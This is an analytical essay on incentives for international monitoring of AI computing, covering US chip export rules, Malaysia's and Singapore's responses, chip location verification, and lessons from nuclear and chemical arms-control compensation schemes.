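In the calculation used earlier, disclosure increases the harm from an attack after the target complies. Suppose again that punishment would do harm of 10, that its probability is 0.8 if the target refuses and 0.4 if it complies, and that the burden of complying is 3. Complying reduces the expected harm from punishment by 8 − 4 = 4, which is more than the burden, so the target complies. If the inspectors' information raised the harm from an attack after compliance to 15, the reduction would be only 8 − 6 = 2, and the target would refuse.

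Disclosing the location of a very large AI data centre reveals little, because satellites can find it. But the draft treaty's register would also include many smaller sites that a foreign air force could not otherwise locate. Inspectors would also learn how long repairs would take, which building was training the most advanced model, and where the power and cooling lines ran. They would put their instruments in those same places. The draft would pass all of this information to the United States and China.

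The parties could limit the danger by sealing the register, like the records of a training run, and opening an entry only when inspectors chose to visit that site. But over several years of random visits, the inspectors would see much of the register.

India and Pakistan have taken a simpler approach. Under an agreement signed in 1988, each promises not to attack the other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities with their coordinates, even through several military crises. The agreement does not provide for inspectors, but each country can retaliate with nuclear weapons if the other breaks its promise. Malaysia could get a similar promise from the United States and China, but it would have no comparable way to enforce it.

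## Chip supply on condition of oversight

Because the United States can stop the next shipment of AI chips, it can put pressure on the countries that buy them without threatening air strikes or sanctions. It uses this leverage to learn where advanced chips are and who uses them. This is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

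Supplying chips on condition of oversight is the closest existing practice to monitoring AI computing, but it is not international monitoring. The records go only to the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China and has no plan to limit AI at home. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia could train a model of any size there, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would learn mainly which chips the company had bought. Malaysia gets no right to inspect data centres in the United States in return.

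### Coercion or exchange

By one test, a supplier's conditions are coercive if refusing them would leave the host worse off than it could have expected to be if the supplier had proposed nothing. If refusing would leave the host where it already was, the two are making an exchange.

| Case | What the host could expect beforehand | What the United States asked for | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
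| China, end-use checks, 2022 | Imports with few visits by American officials | Visits, or listed firms would lose suppliers | Coercion |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Few advanced chips, each sale needing a licence | Security measures and reports | Exchange |
| China, H200 chips, 2026 | No H200s | Screening of remote users, among other terms | Exchange |
| Malaysia and four other countries, 2026 | Most imports without a licence | Customer information and help with enforcement | Coercion |

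The answer depends on when one starts measuring. The United States began requiring licences for the Gulf states in 2023, so an Emirati official could say that Washington took away easy access to chips and then attached conditions to restoring it. An American official could reply that Malaysia had no right to expect easy supply indefinitely. The table measures from just before each demand, because governments make roughly that comparison when they decide how to respond.

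A state that gained from accepting oversight in exchange for chips wants the arrangement to last, while one that accepted under pressure has a reason to look for another supplier.

### The American rule of November 2026

From May 2025 the United States let most countries buy advanced chips without a licence. Chinese companies could not buy the best ones, but they could rent them in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop such rentals. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

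The rule measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For an H100 this comes to 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The threshold is 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure and calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would also be enough. The relevant capacity is what a data centre provides to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

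Suppose that the foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia orders 1,000 more H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to a Chinese customer. The rule would work as follows:

1. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are under the same requirement, since BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there.
2. The supplier must also find out who will use the chips. It has to collect the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.
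3. The Chinese customer's 800 chips come to 12.7 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence for that use as well. Renting 400 chips at each of two sites would not help if the sites worked as a single system.
4. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.
5. BIS decides case by case. For the five named countries, it considers how good the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement.
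6. Suppose the customer had rented only 700 chips at first and later wanted 800. The operator would then need American permission, although no chip had moved.

National Law Review (2026) reports that the sixth step can apply to chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company.

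Two groups get easier treatment. Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need the licence for the five countries if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the parties, products, quantities and dates. They still need one to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that only run recommendation systems for shops or social media are exempt from the limit on Chinese customers if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Only this exemption depends on what the chips compute, and BIS relies on a declaration to find that out.

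Governments face pressure too. The US Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists the possible penalties as import restrictions, new licence rules and additions to the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist. Import restrictions would be the most clearly coercive, because they could hurt exporters who have never handled a chip.

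The rule is a fairly loose limit on training. A Chinese tenant could use 758 H100s without a licence and, at the working speed assumed earlier, reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 38 days. The same cluster could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months. It would draw less than a megawatt, well below what satellites can reliably detect, so enforcement will depend almost entirely on customer records.

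The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law giving it power to regulate the practice. Congress has not passed one. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of the capacity, and tells violators to report themselves. Operators that followed the earlier advice might reasonably doubt the current advice.

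### Malaysia's offer to count its chips

Malaysia had been tightening its controls for more than a year before the rule. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). That July, a Malaysian directive began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. The directive largely copied the American definitions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips*. The directive came shortly before an August deadline in tariff talks, and w.media's *Malaysia imposes curbs on exports of US-origin AI chips* reports that some observers saw it as a concession.

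A former BIS official thought Malaysia's new permits might persuade Washington to loosen its restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). Instead, Malaysia was among the five countries named in November 2026. By Pauly's reasoning, that gives Malaysia less reason to believe its next concession will be enough.

On 12 November, a few days before the rule appeared, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced a plan to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wanted to know who operated each site and which large cloud companies used it. Johari said that some firms had rented space, imported chips and shipped them out again, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He said the Americans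 could ask his government if they wanted to confirm where chips were.

Power figures will help only a little. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, so a hall whose chips drew 10 megawatts might hold about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. The B200s would have roughly 60 percent more processing performance in total. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips often run below their rating and that other equipment in the building makes the figure even less precise. A hall that draws far too little power for its declared imports would still be worth visiting, but the minister did not say whether officials would visit any.

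Johari soon narrowed the plan, telling a Malaysian newspaper that the duty to disclose would apply only to chips under American export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Chinese chips would therefore not appear in the register. This is adequate for enforcing an American export rule but would be a serious gap in any monitoring of AI itself. The government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027.

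Johari also said that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers from China. Operators had never had to provide them, and most had promised their clients confidentiality. Some only rent out floor space and power and may not know who uses the chips. On 1 December he told parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips and that he had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A government that has to ask another country who is importing chips into its territory could make a false declaration under a treaty in good faith.

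Malaysia has a clear economic incentive to cooperate. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The bank CIMB estimated that the US chip curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, assuming a six-month disruption and delays to a quarter of construction. The second finance minister said "We will comply" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. When the United States blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, the Malaysian trade ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to serve them.

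All this happened within about three weeks, and most of it is promises. Malaysia also has its own reasons to keep better records, since it wants to know who is reserving its electricity.

### Singapore's invitation and its neighbours' complaints

Singapore went further than Malaysia on inspection. The day after Washington announced the rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could facilitate American checks on how companies there use AI chips. It had done so in June 2025, when BIS officers examined goods and documents at Megaspeed (The Straits Times, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Wong also said Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce" other countries' export controls, according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026).

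Singapore does consent to foreign inspection of AI hardware, but only narrowly. It decides whether to allow each visit, the visitors come from the supplier, and they check whether a company obeyed export rules. Singapore also gives up fairly little. Nvidia booked 22 percent of its revenue there, but only about 1 percent of its chips were in use in the country in 2025, and the government says it knows exactly where those are.

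Singapore and the United States have not helped each other equally. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned of BIS's interest only around June, when the Americans asked to visit. Digital minister Josephine Teo said Singapore then sought American assistance and got very little information from Supermicro, the American server maker that Singapore believed was involved (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

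Local companies also object that an American cloud company in Singapore can receive chips without a licence, while the local firm Singtel needs one. Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore observed in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that two companies in the same building could face different rules. When West Germany made a similar complaint about nuclear inspections, the United States offered to open its own civilian plants to inspection, but it has made no such offer for AI chips.

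When reports of a similar rule circulated in July 2025, the head of a technology firm in Thailand warned that the country might have to turn to Chinese technology if it could not get Western chips (Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*). The American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk explained in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Thailand was on the list because, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers there.

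China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. By the test used here, the charge has some merit as applied to the five host countries.

### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia did better than Malaysia despite starting from a worse position. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each GB300 counts as one B300 processor, 35,000 of them have about the processing performance of 119,000 H100s, or 157 times the threshold in the later rule.

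G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was discussing the details with both companies and would monitor compliance. Neither announcement mentioned inspectors. They also didn't explain what the reports would contain, or whether BIS could see which customers used the chips and for what, so the public descriptions don't show how strict the oversight would be.

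In July 2026 the United States relaxed its terms for the UAE. UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and several American companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The officer's presence doesn't establish a right to enter data centres.

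The relaxation is hard to read as a reward for transparency. The rule's text praises Emirati export controls, but it gives at least as much space to the country's help in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* also credits the war and trade. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export category outside the multilateral export control regimes. A host state might conclude that being a useful ally does more to improve its access to chips than keeping good records.

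The approval does not override controls on how chips are used, so G42 would presumably still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

### Visits that needed Beijing's permission

The United States has also sought access inside China. A 2004 understanding allowed American officers to make end-use checks there, which are visits to confirm that exported controlled goods are at the location the buyer declared and are being used as declared. The Chinese commerce ministry had to agree to each check and sent its own officials along.

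China's commerce ministry arranged few inspection visits during the pandemic. In February 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List because it could not check them. Companies can still sell to listed organisations, but they must do more paperwork and cannot use the usual licence exceptions.

Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it would move to put the company on the Entity List, which for most firms means losing American technology altogether. Because the policy penalized individual companies for their ministry's refusal, it gave them a strong reason to lobby the ministry.

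Visits soon resumed. In December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after successful checks, and it removed another 27 in August 2023, shortly before the US commerce secretary went to Beijing. China was still lifting its pandemic restrictions when the first group was removed, so the end of those restrictions can't easily explain why visits resumed. Better relations may have helped with the second group.

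Russia did not comply, and BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List in December 2022. By then the United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the listing cut off little more. The same threat had worked on a country whose firms still bought from American suppliers.

Even when the host is willing, an inspection shows only the conditions on the day of the visit. An officer can match serial numbers to an invoice, but the chips may leave the next week, or stay in their racks while a customer in another country uses them. BIS's visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 did not settle whether the company was complying with export rules, and BIS blacklisted it seventeen months later.

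### Chips that report their location

A chip that could prove its location would make many of these visits unnecessary. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

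A location check based on response time can overestimate a chip's distance if the connection is slow, but it can't underestimate it. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to steal the chip's key or leave the chip unconnected, and a chip that didn't respond would be a reason to investigate. The check doesn't detect remote use, so a chip in Johor would pass even if a company in Shenzhen were renting it.

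The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location and oblige exporters to report chips found in the wrong place. The bill had not passed by 3 December 2026, when Chen's *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* described it as likely to pass. It will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending in early January. Nvidia, which opposed mandatory tracking, announced optional software in December 2025 that lets owners monitor their chips, including their location.

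China objected before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American controls. The regulator cited the proposals in Congress and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of either.

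The summons may have been partly a way to steer Chinese firms towards domestic chips, which Beijing already wanted them to buy. But the fear has some basis. Reporting a location and disabling a chip are separate functions, but a buyer who can't inspect the design has to trust the seller about which of them the chip has. Some American proposals, including the draft treaty, involve remote shutdown. China would be more likely to accept location checks if its own engineers could examine the mechanism and if American chips in American data centres had it too.

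### Where the supplier's leverage runs out

Smuggling is the most direct way around a supplier's conditions. Chen cites reports that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China through a network linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At the price of $30,000 per H100 implied by Baker and colleagues, $7.5 billion would buy 250,000 H100s, though the sum probably includes servers and newer chips. Even half that number would be several times the 29,000 chips needed for the earlier example of a 10^26 run.

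Unclear rules may have let through as many chips as smuggling did. After the United States dropped an earlier worldwide licensing plan in May 2025, Chinese companies bought chips for their subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. A year later BIS said such sales had needed a licence all along. Asia Times reports industry estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips may have reached these subsidiaries by then. The November rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, where Chinese companies can apparently still rent computing power.

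Conditions on chip sales also have no force if the buyer doesn't want the chips. Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license sales of the H200 to China, on terms set out in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) and the text of the rule. The chips must pass independent testing in the United States, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the buyer must also screen its own customers, including remote users. In principle, these terms let Washington see who uses American chips inside China, but there is little to see because, as Bessent said in November, Chinese firms were ordering few H200s.

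One reason for low Chinese demand for H200s is Beijing's support for domestic chips. Another may be that Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad with less scrutiny. Moonshot's servers in Thailand, for example, were a generation ahead of the H200. If access to chips abroad was the main reason, the November rule should increase Chinese demand for H200s during 2027. If demand stays low, Beijing's policy of self-reliance is probably the better explanation, and supply conditions will lose what influence they still have over China.

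A supplier can only withhold future deliveries. Under the rule, existing data centres must get a licence or "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. A host that already had enough chips could ignore the warning and keep running them for years.

Malaysia's industry is still growing, and each new data hall needs American chips. It promised within days to comply, as one would expect of a host with a lot under construction and no comparable supplier. China had more to lose in 2022 than in 2026. In 2022 it let American officers in to keep its firms supplied, but it later questioned the H20 and bought few H200s. So dependence on American chips seems to explain these responses better than a general attitude to sovereignty does, though a handful of cases over four years can't prove it. Pressure also gives a host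 a reason to become less dependent, and Chinese suppliers would gladly sell to Thailand or Malaysia once they have chips to spare.

Making chip supply conditional on oversight would also miss the largest host, the United States, which designs most of the chips. It depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to get them made, so those three could in theory demand to know what American data centres are doing before supplying anything more. None has tried, and all three rely on the United States for their defence.

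## Compensation and the benefits of membership

A host that already has the chips it wants can ignore a supplier's conditions, so governments that want monitoring to last have looked for other incentives. Compensation, such as fuel to replace the output of a reactor the host has shut down, offsets what the host loses by letting inspectors in. A membership benefit, such as cheap computing or access to a market closed to outsiders, lasts only while the host stays in the agreement.

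Suppose inspections cost a host $1.3 billion a year and another government pays it $5 billion for signing. Once paid, the host keeps the money whether or not the inspectors stay, and it could save $1.3 billion a year by expelling them. Yearly payments would give it a reason to let the inspectors stay, but the host would then depend on the payer's legislature to approve the money every year.

### What a host would have to gain

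A host has reason to accept monitoring if

P + M + T > S + A + F

On the left, P stands for payments, M for membership benefits and T for penalties the host avoids. On the right, S, A and F stand for the costs in secrecy, autonomy and forgone activity. All six are in dollars per year to make the comparison easier to follow. No government can price its secrets accurately, but it still has to weigh them against the gains.

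In a hypothetical case, a coalition offers two host states the same package of $200 million a year, a reliable supply of chips, access to advanced models and a promise of no new tariffs. The first is a small country that rents data centres to foreign customers and has no AI developers of its own. The second is a major power whose companies build some of the best models.

| Value in $ billion a year | Small host | Major power |
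|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chips and models | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tariffs avoided | 0.8 | 4 |
| **Total gains** | **2.5** | **5.2** |
| Lost secrecy | 0.3 | 30 |
| Lost autonomy | 0.4 | 10 |
| Forgone activity | 0.6 | 60 |
| **Total costs** | **1.3** | **100** |

The small host accepts monitoring because its data centres need imported chips and most of the secrets on its machines belong to customers, though some of those customers would leave. Without the chips and models, its gains would fall to $1 billion and it would refuse.

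The major power refuses because it makes its own models and inspectors might see work for its armed forces. Multiplying the payment by a hundred would raise its gains to only about $25 billion.

A rival's restraint could change the major power's answer. Suppose a halt to the rival's programme would be worth $120 billion a year to the major power. If monitoring made it 90 percent sure that the rival had stopped, the expected value of the halt would be $108 billion and the major power would accept. If it were only 75 percent sure, its total gains would be $95.2 billion and it would refuse, even before counting the extra damage from being deceived. The major power therefore mainly needs good evidence about its rival, while money can persuade the small host.

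*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar choice. One government proposes a level of monitoring for both, and the other accepts or refuses. Each prefers mutual restraint to a race, but without monitoring each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Neither will accept verification whose burden exceeds the difference between the value it expects from cooperation and the value it expects from the race.

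A country that expects to win the AI race will therefore offer little for an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that the incentive to sign may depend heavily on the gap between the leading country and the next. A small host may also weigh the benefits differently if it decides to build advanced models itself. ICT4Peace (2026) warns that this ambition can make a country less willing to accept outside limits. The United Arab Emirates, which obtained its chips on American terms, has that ambition.

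### Fuel and reactors for a freeze

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its working reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger ones under construction and its plant for extracting plutonium. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of two replacement reactors was ready. The replacements had a target date of 2003 and a design that made it harder to obtain material for bombs.

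The oil was a close match for the electricity that North Korea gave up. A tonne holds about 40 gigajoules, and an ordinary power station turns roughly 35 percent of that into electricity:

500,000 × 40 × 0.35 = 7 million gigajoules a year, or about 220 megawatts

The three frozen reactors had a planned capacity of 255 megawatts, but only the smallest, rated at 5 megawatts, was running. The United States was therefore paying mostly for electricity that North Korea had only planned to generate. A country that agreed to cancel data centres might likewise ask to be paid for computing capacity it had planned but not yet built.

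Most of the oil arrived, though often late because Congress was reluctant to fund it. An international consortium poured the first foundation concrete for the reactors in August 2002 but abandoned the project in 2006, when it was about a third complete, after spending about $1.5 billion of a $4.6 billion budget.

The inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm the freeze for eight years, but the framework postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made, which had started the crisis. North Korea had to settle that only when a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the key nuclear components arrived, and the project never got that far. The inspectors also had no practical way to search the rest of the country for secret enrichment work.

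The freeze still achieved more than its reputation suggests. American officials had estimated that the two larger reactors could make enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year, and North Korea never finished either of them. The oil doesn't fully explain this, since the United States had been considering air strikes a few months before the deal.

### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

In late 1991 the US Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades the resulting Nunn-Lugar programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles.

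Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads from the Soviet Union and bargained over them for two years. In January 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, debt relief, security assurances and American money. Two months later President Bill Clinton doubled the American offer for dismantling to $350 million. The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996.

Ukraine's nuclear disarmament is probably the best result that compensation has achieved in arms control. But Ukraine did not have the codes to launch the missiles and would have struggled to maintain the warheads, so it gave up less than one would assume from the number of weapons.

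In Russia, American officials could check how recipients used equipment the United States had paid for, and they could watch crews cut up missiles and blow up silos. Russia did not let the Americans into the plants where it took warheads apart. The United States spent more than $300 million on a plutonium store at Mayak, which opened in 2003, but the two governments never completed an agreement to let Americans confirm what was inside. Another plant, which cost about $95 million, was supposed to destroy rocket fuel, but Russia used the fuel to launch satellites.

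A commercial deal secured better access. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. American monitors regularly visited the plants that diluted the uranium. Russia earned money with each shipment, so it had a continuing reason to admit the monitors, which a grant for a finished building did not provide.

Russia let its original 1992 dismantlement agreement with the United States expire in 2013. By then Russia was much richer and no longer needed American money enough to accept the access that came with it. A host with a fast-growing AI industry could stop needing its compensation sooner.

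### Nuclear technology in return for inspections

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty relies more on membership benefits. It recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge. In 1992 the main supplier countries agreed to make new sales of reactors and fuel only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. *Inspectors for Peace*, Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, argues that combining inspection with technical help was pivotal to the agency's acceptance.

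The benefit became less exclusive in 2008, when the suppliers made an exception for India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. India accepted inspections at its civilian plants in return, but a government weighing whether to join could see that a sufficiently important country might get much of the benefit without joining.

The United Arab Emirates' 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States required it to bring the IAEA's additional protocol, which allows wider inspections, into force before American companies could receive export licences. The protocol took effect in 2010. The Emirates wanted foreign reactors and had no weapons programme to hide, so it gave up little by accepting the inspections.

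The IAEA also helps members with projects such as cancer treatment, pest control and reactor safety. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* tests whether politics affects who receives this aid, using data on 157 member states from 2004 to 2012. The data contain 1,313 observations, each covering one country in one year. The analysis compares countries that had the additional protocol in force with those that did not, and uses votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how far each country's preferences were from those of the United States.

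Countries that had accepted the protocol were more likely to receive aid the following year, and sometimes received more of it, but only if their preferences differed from America's. Getmansky interprets this as aid in exchange for concessions from countries otherwise unlikely to cooperate. The data do not distinguish countries whose requests the agency refused from those that never applied, which could distort the result.

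The study tests whether accepting inspections led to aid, not whether the prospect of aid led countries to accept inspections. There is little statistical evidence for the second link. The aid was also small, averaging about $403,000 per country a year in 2009 dollars. Accepting the protocol was not a formal condition for aid, and Brazil was among the ten largest recipients without accepting it. So technical help may have made the agency more popular, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded many governments with serious objections to inspection.

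The major powers also gave up less. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the additional protocols that Russia and China accepted give inspectors no physical access to any facility. Both must report nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that don't have nuclear weapons. Despite the benefits of membership, neither accepted the inspections that those countries did.

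### Trade only with members

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members an advantage by restricting their trade with outsiders. Since 2000 it has forbidden members to trade with countries outside the treaty in a list of chemicals that are useful for both weapons and industry. For a longer list of common industrial chemicals, an outside buyer has to provide a certificate stating how it will use them.

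These rules gave American chemical companies a reason to support a treaty that would bring inspectors into their plants. Their trade association told the Senate that staying out could cost the industry up to $600 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of American chemical exports. The association was lobbying, so it had reason to choose a high figure. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, four days before it took effect. The companies' support helped, but the treaty also had strong military and diplomatic backing.

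Egypt and North Korea have never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. All three stay out for security reasons that matter more to them than trade in a few chemicals. Taiwan, by contrast, can't join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so its companies can face restrictions meant for countries that refuse inspection. An AI agreement with similar trade rules would need an exception for Taiwan's chip industry.

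### What AI proposals offer

Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would spread AI's benefits and monitor national regulators, and a separate agreement that would allow advanced chips to go only to countries that complied with its rules. This would be cheap for the governments offering the benefit, because members would pay for their own chips, but chip companies would lose sales to non-members. Members would have a reason to stay, since chips become outdated within a few years. Belfield admits that the scheme would encourage smuggling and seem unfair to the countries left out, and that it could antagonise China.

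*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal by Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify countries instead of individual data centres. Certified countries would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as members of the chemical treaty restrict trade in chemicals with non-members.

Shared compute would cost governments more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, in which countries would split the cost of a large cluster and businesses in every member country could use the models trained on it. At $30,000 each, the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 10^26 run would cost about $870 million, excluding buildings and electricity, which is less than CERN's annual budget. Keeping up with the leading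 companies could cost far more. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent, and total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that only a shared project be legally allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Countries with no chance of winning a race to develop it would gain some influence over the technology and a share of its benefits. The proposal offers the least to the United States and China, whose consent matters most, because they would have to give up their own leading projects.

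France has promoted smaller schemes. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. If "1% AI" meant 1 percent of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, it would cover 200,000 chips, worth about $6 billion at the same price. A foundation called Current AI did start at the summit with $400 million, but countries do not have to accept inspectors to receive its money.

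Other proposals would offer access to finished models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) calculates that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month in early 2025, which was around 9 percent of monthly economic output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Providing this much use to 10 million people would have cost nearly $2.2 billion a year at those prices, which were falling quickly.

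Companies already sell their ordinary models in most countries, so many host states don't need a treaty to get them. Access to a restricted model would be a stronger incentive. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, only to selected defenders, whom Dodge and Hochberg call a privileged class. A government worried about its banks and power grid might accept a good deal of monitoring to join such a group, because it could not buy the same protection elsewhere.

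Help with safety is harder to reserve for members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint research project with exceptional computing resources and access to models. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, since a dangerous system in a non-member country could harm members too. To attract members, it could license its other commercially valuable inventions to them cheaply. Dennis and colleagues note that top AI researchers can earn more than $1 million a year, so a staff of 300 at that salary would cost at least $300 million a year before computing costs.

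Governments or companies could also share AI profits directly. This would give recipients the most freedom, but the record of foreign aid is discouraging. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues.

Draft treaties tend to be vague about benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides only that members should work in good faith towards distributing AI's benefits. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues describes inspections in detail, but its accompanying report only briefly mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as reasons to join.

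### When benefits spread the danger

President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the creation of the IAEA and a wave of civilian nuclear aid. Some of that aid ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. Dodge and Hochberg argue that an AI agreement built on sharing technology would likewise help determined countries to develop weapons.

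Some statistical evidence supports the worry. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to have weapons programmes. But the causation could run the other way, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for such help.

Other researchers doubt that civilian programmes are so dangerous. Hymans (2011) argues that foreign cooperation can weaken a developing country's weapons programme, partly by giving its scientists contacts abroad and a chance to leave. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countervailing pressures have usually prevented civilian programmes from producing bombs, and attributes those pressures largely to policies adopted by people who feared that outcome. On that view, Atoms for Peace was less harmful than critics say because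 governments took the danger seriously and added controls. India had promised to use its reactor peacefully, but IAEA inspectors did not monitor it.

The danger of sharing AI depends largely on what the members share. A country that uses a model over the internet doesn't receive the model's parameters or the chips to train another. Members could also offer older models, or ones built for a narrow purpose such as medical diagnosis. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because developers can train a new model on an existing one's answers. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models.

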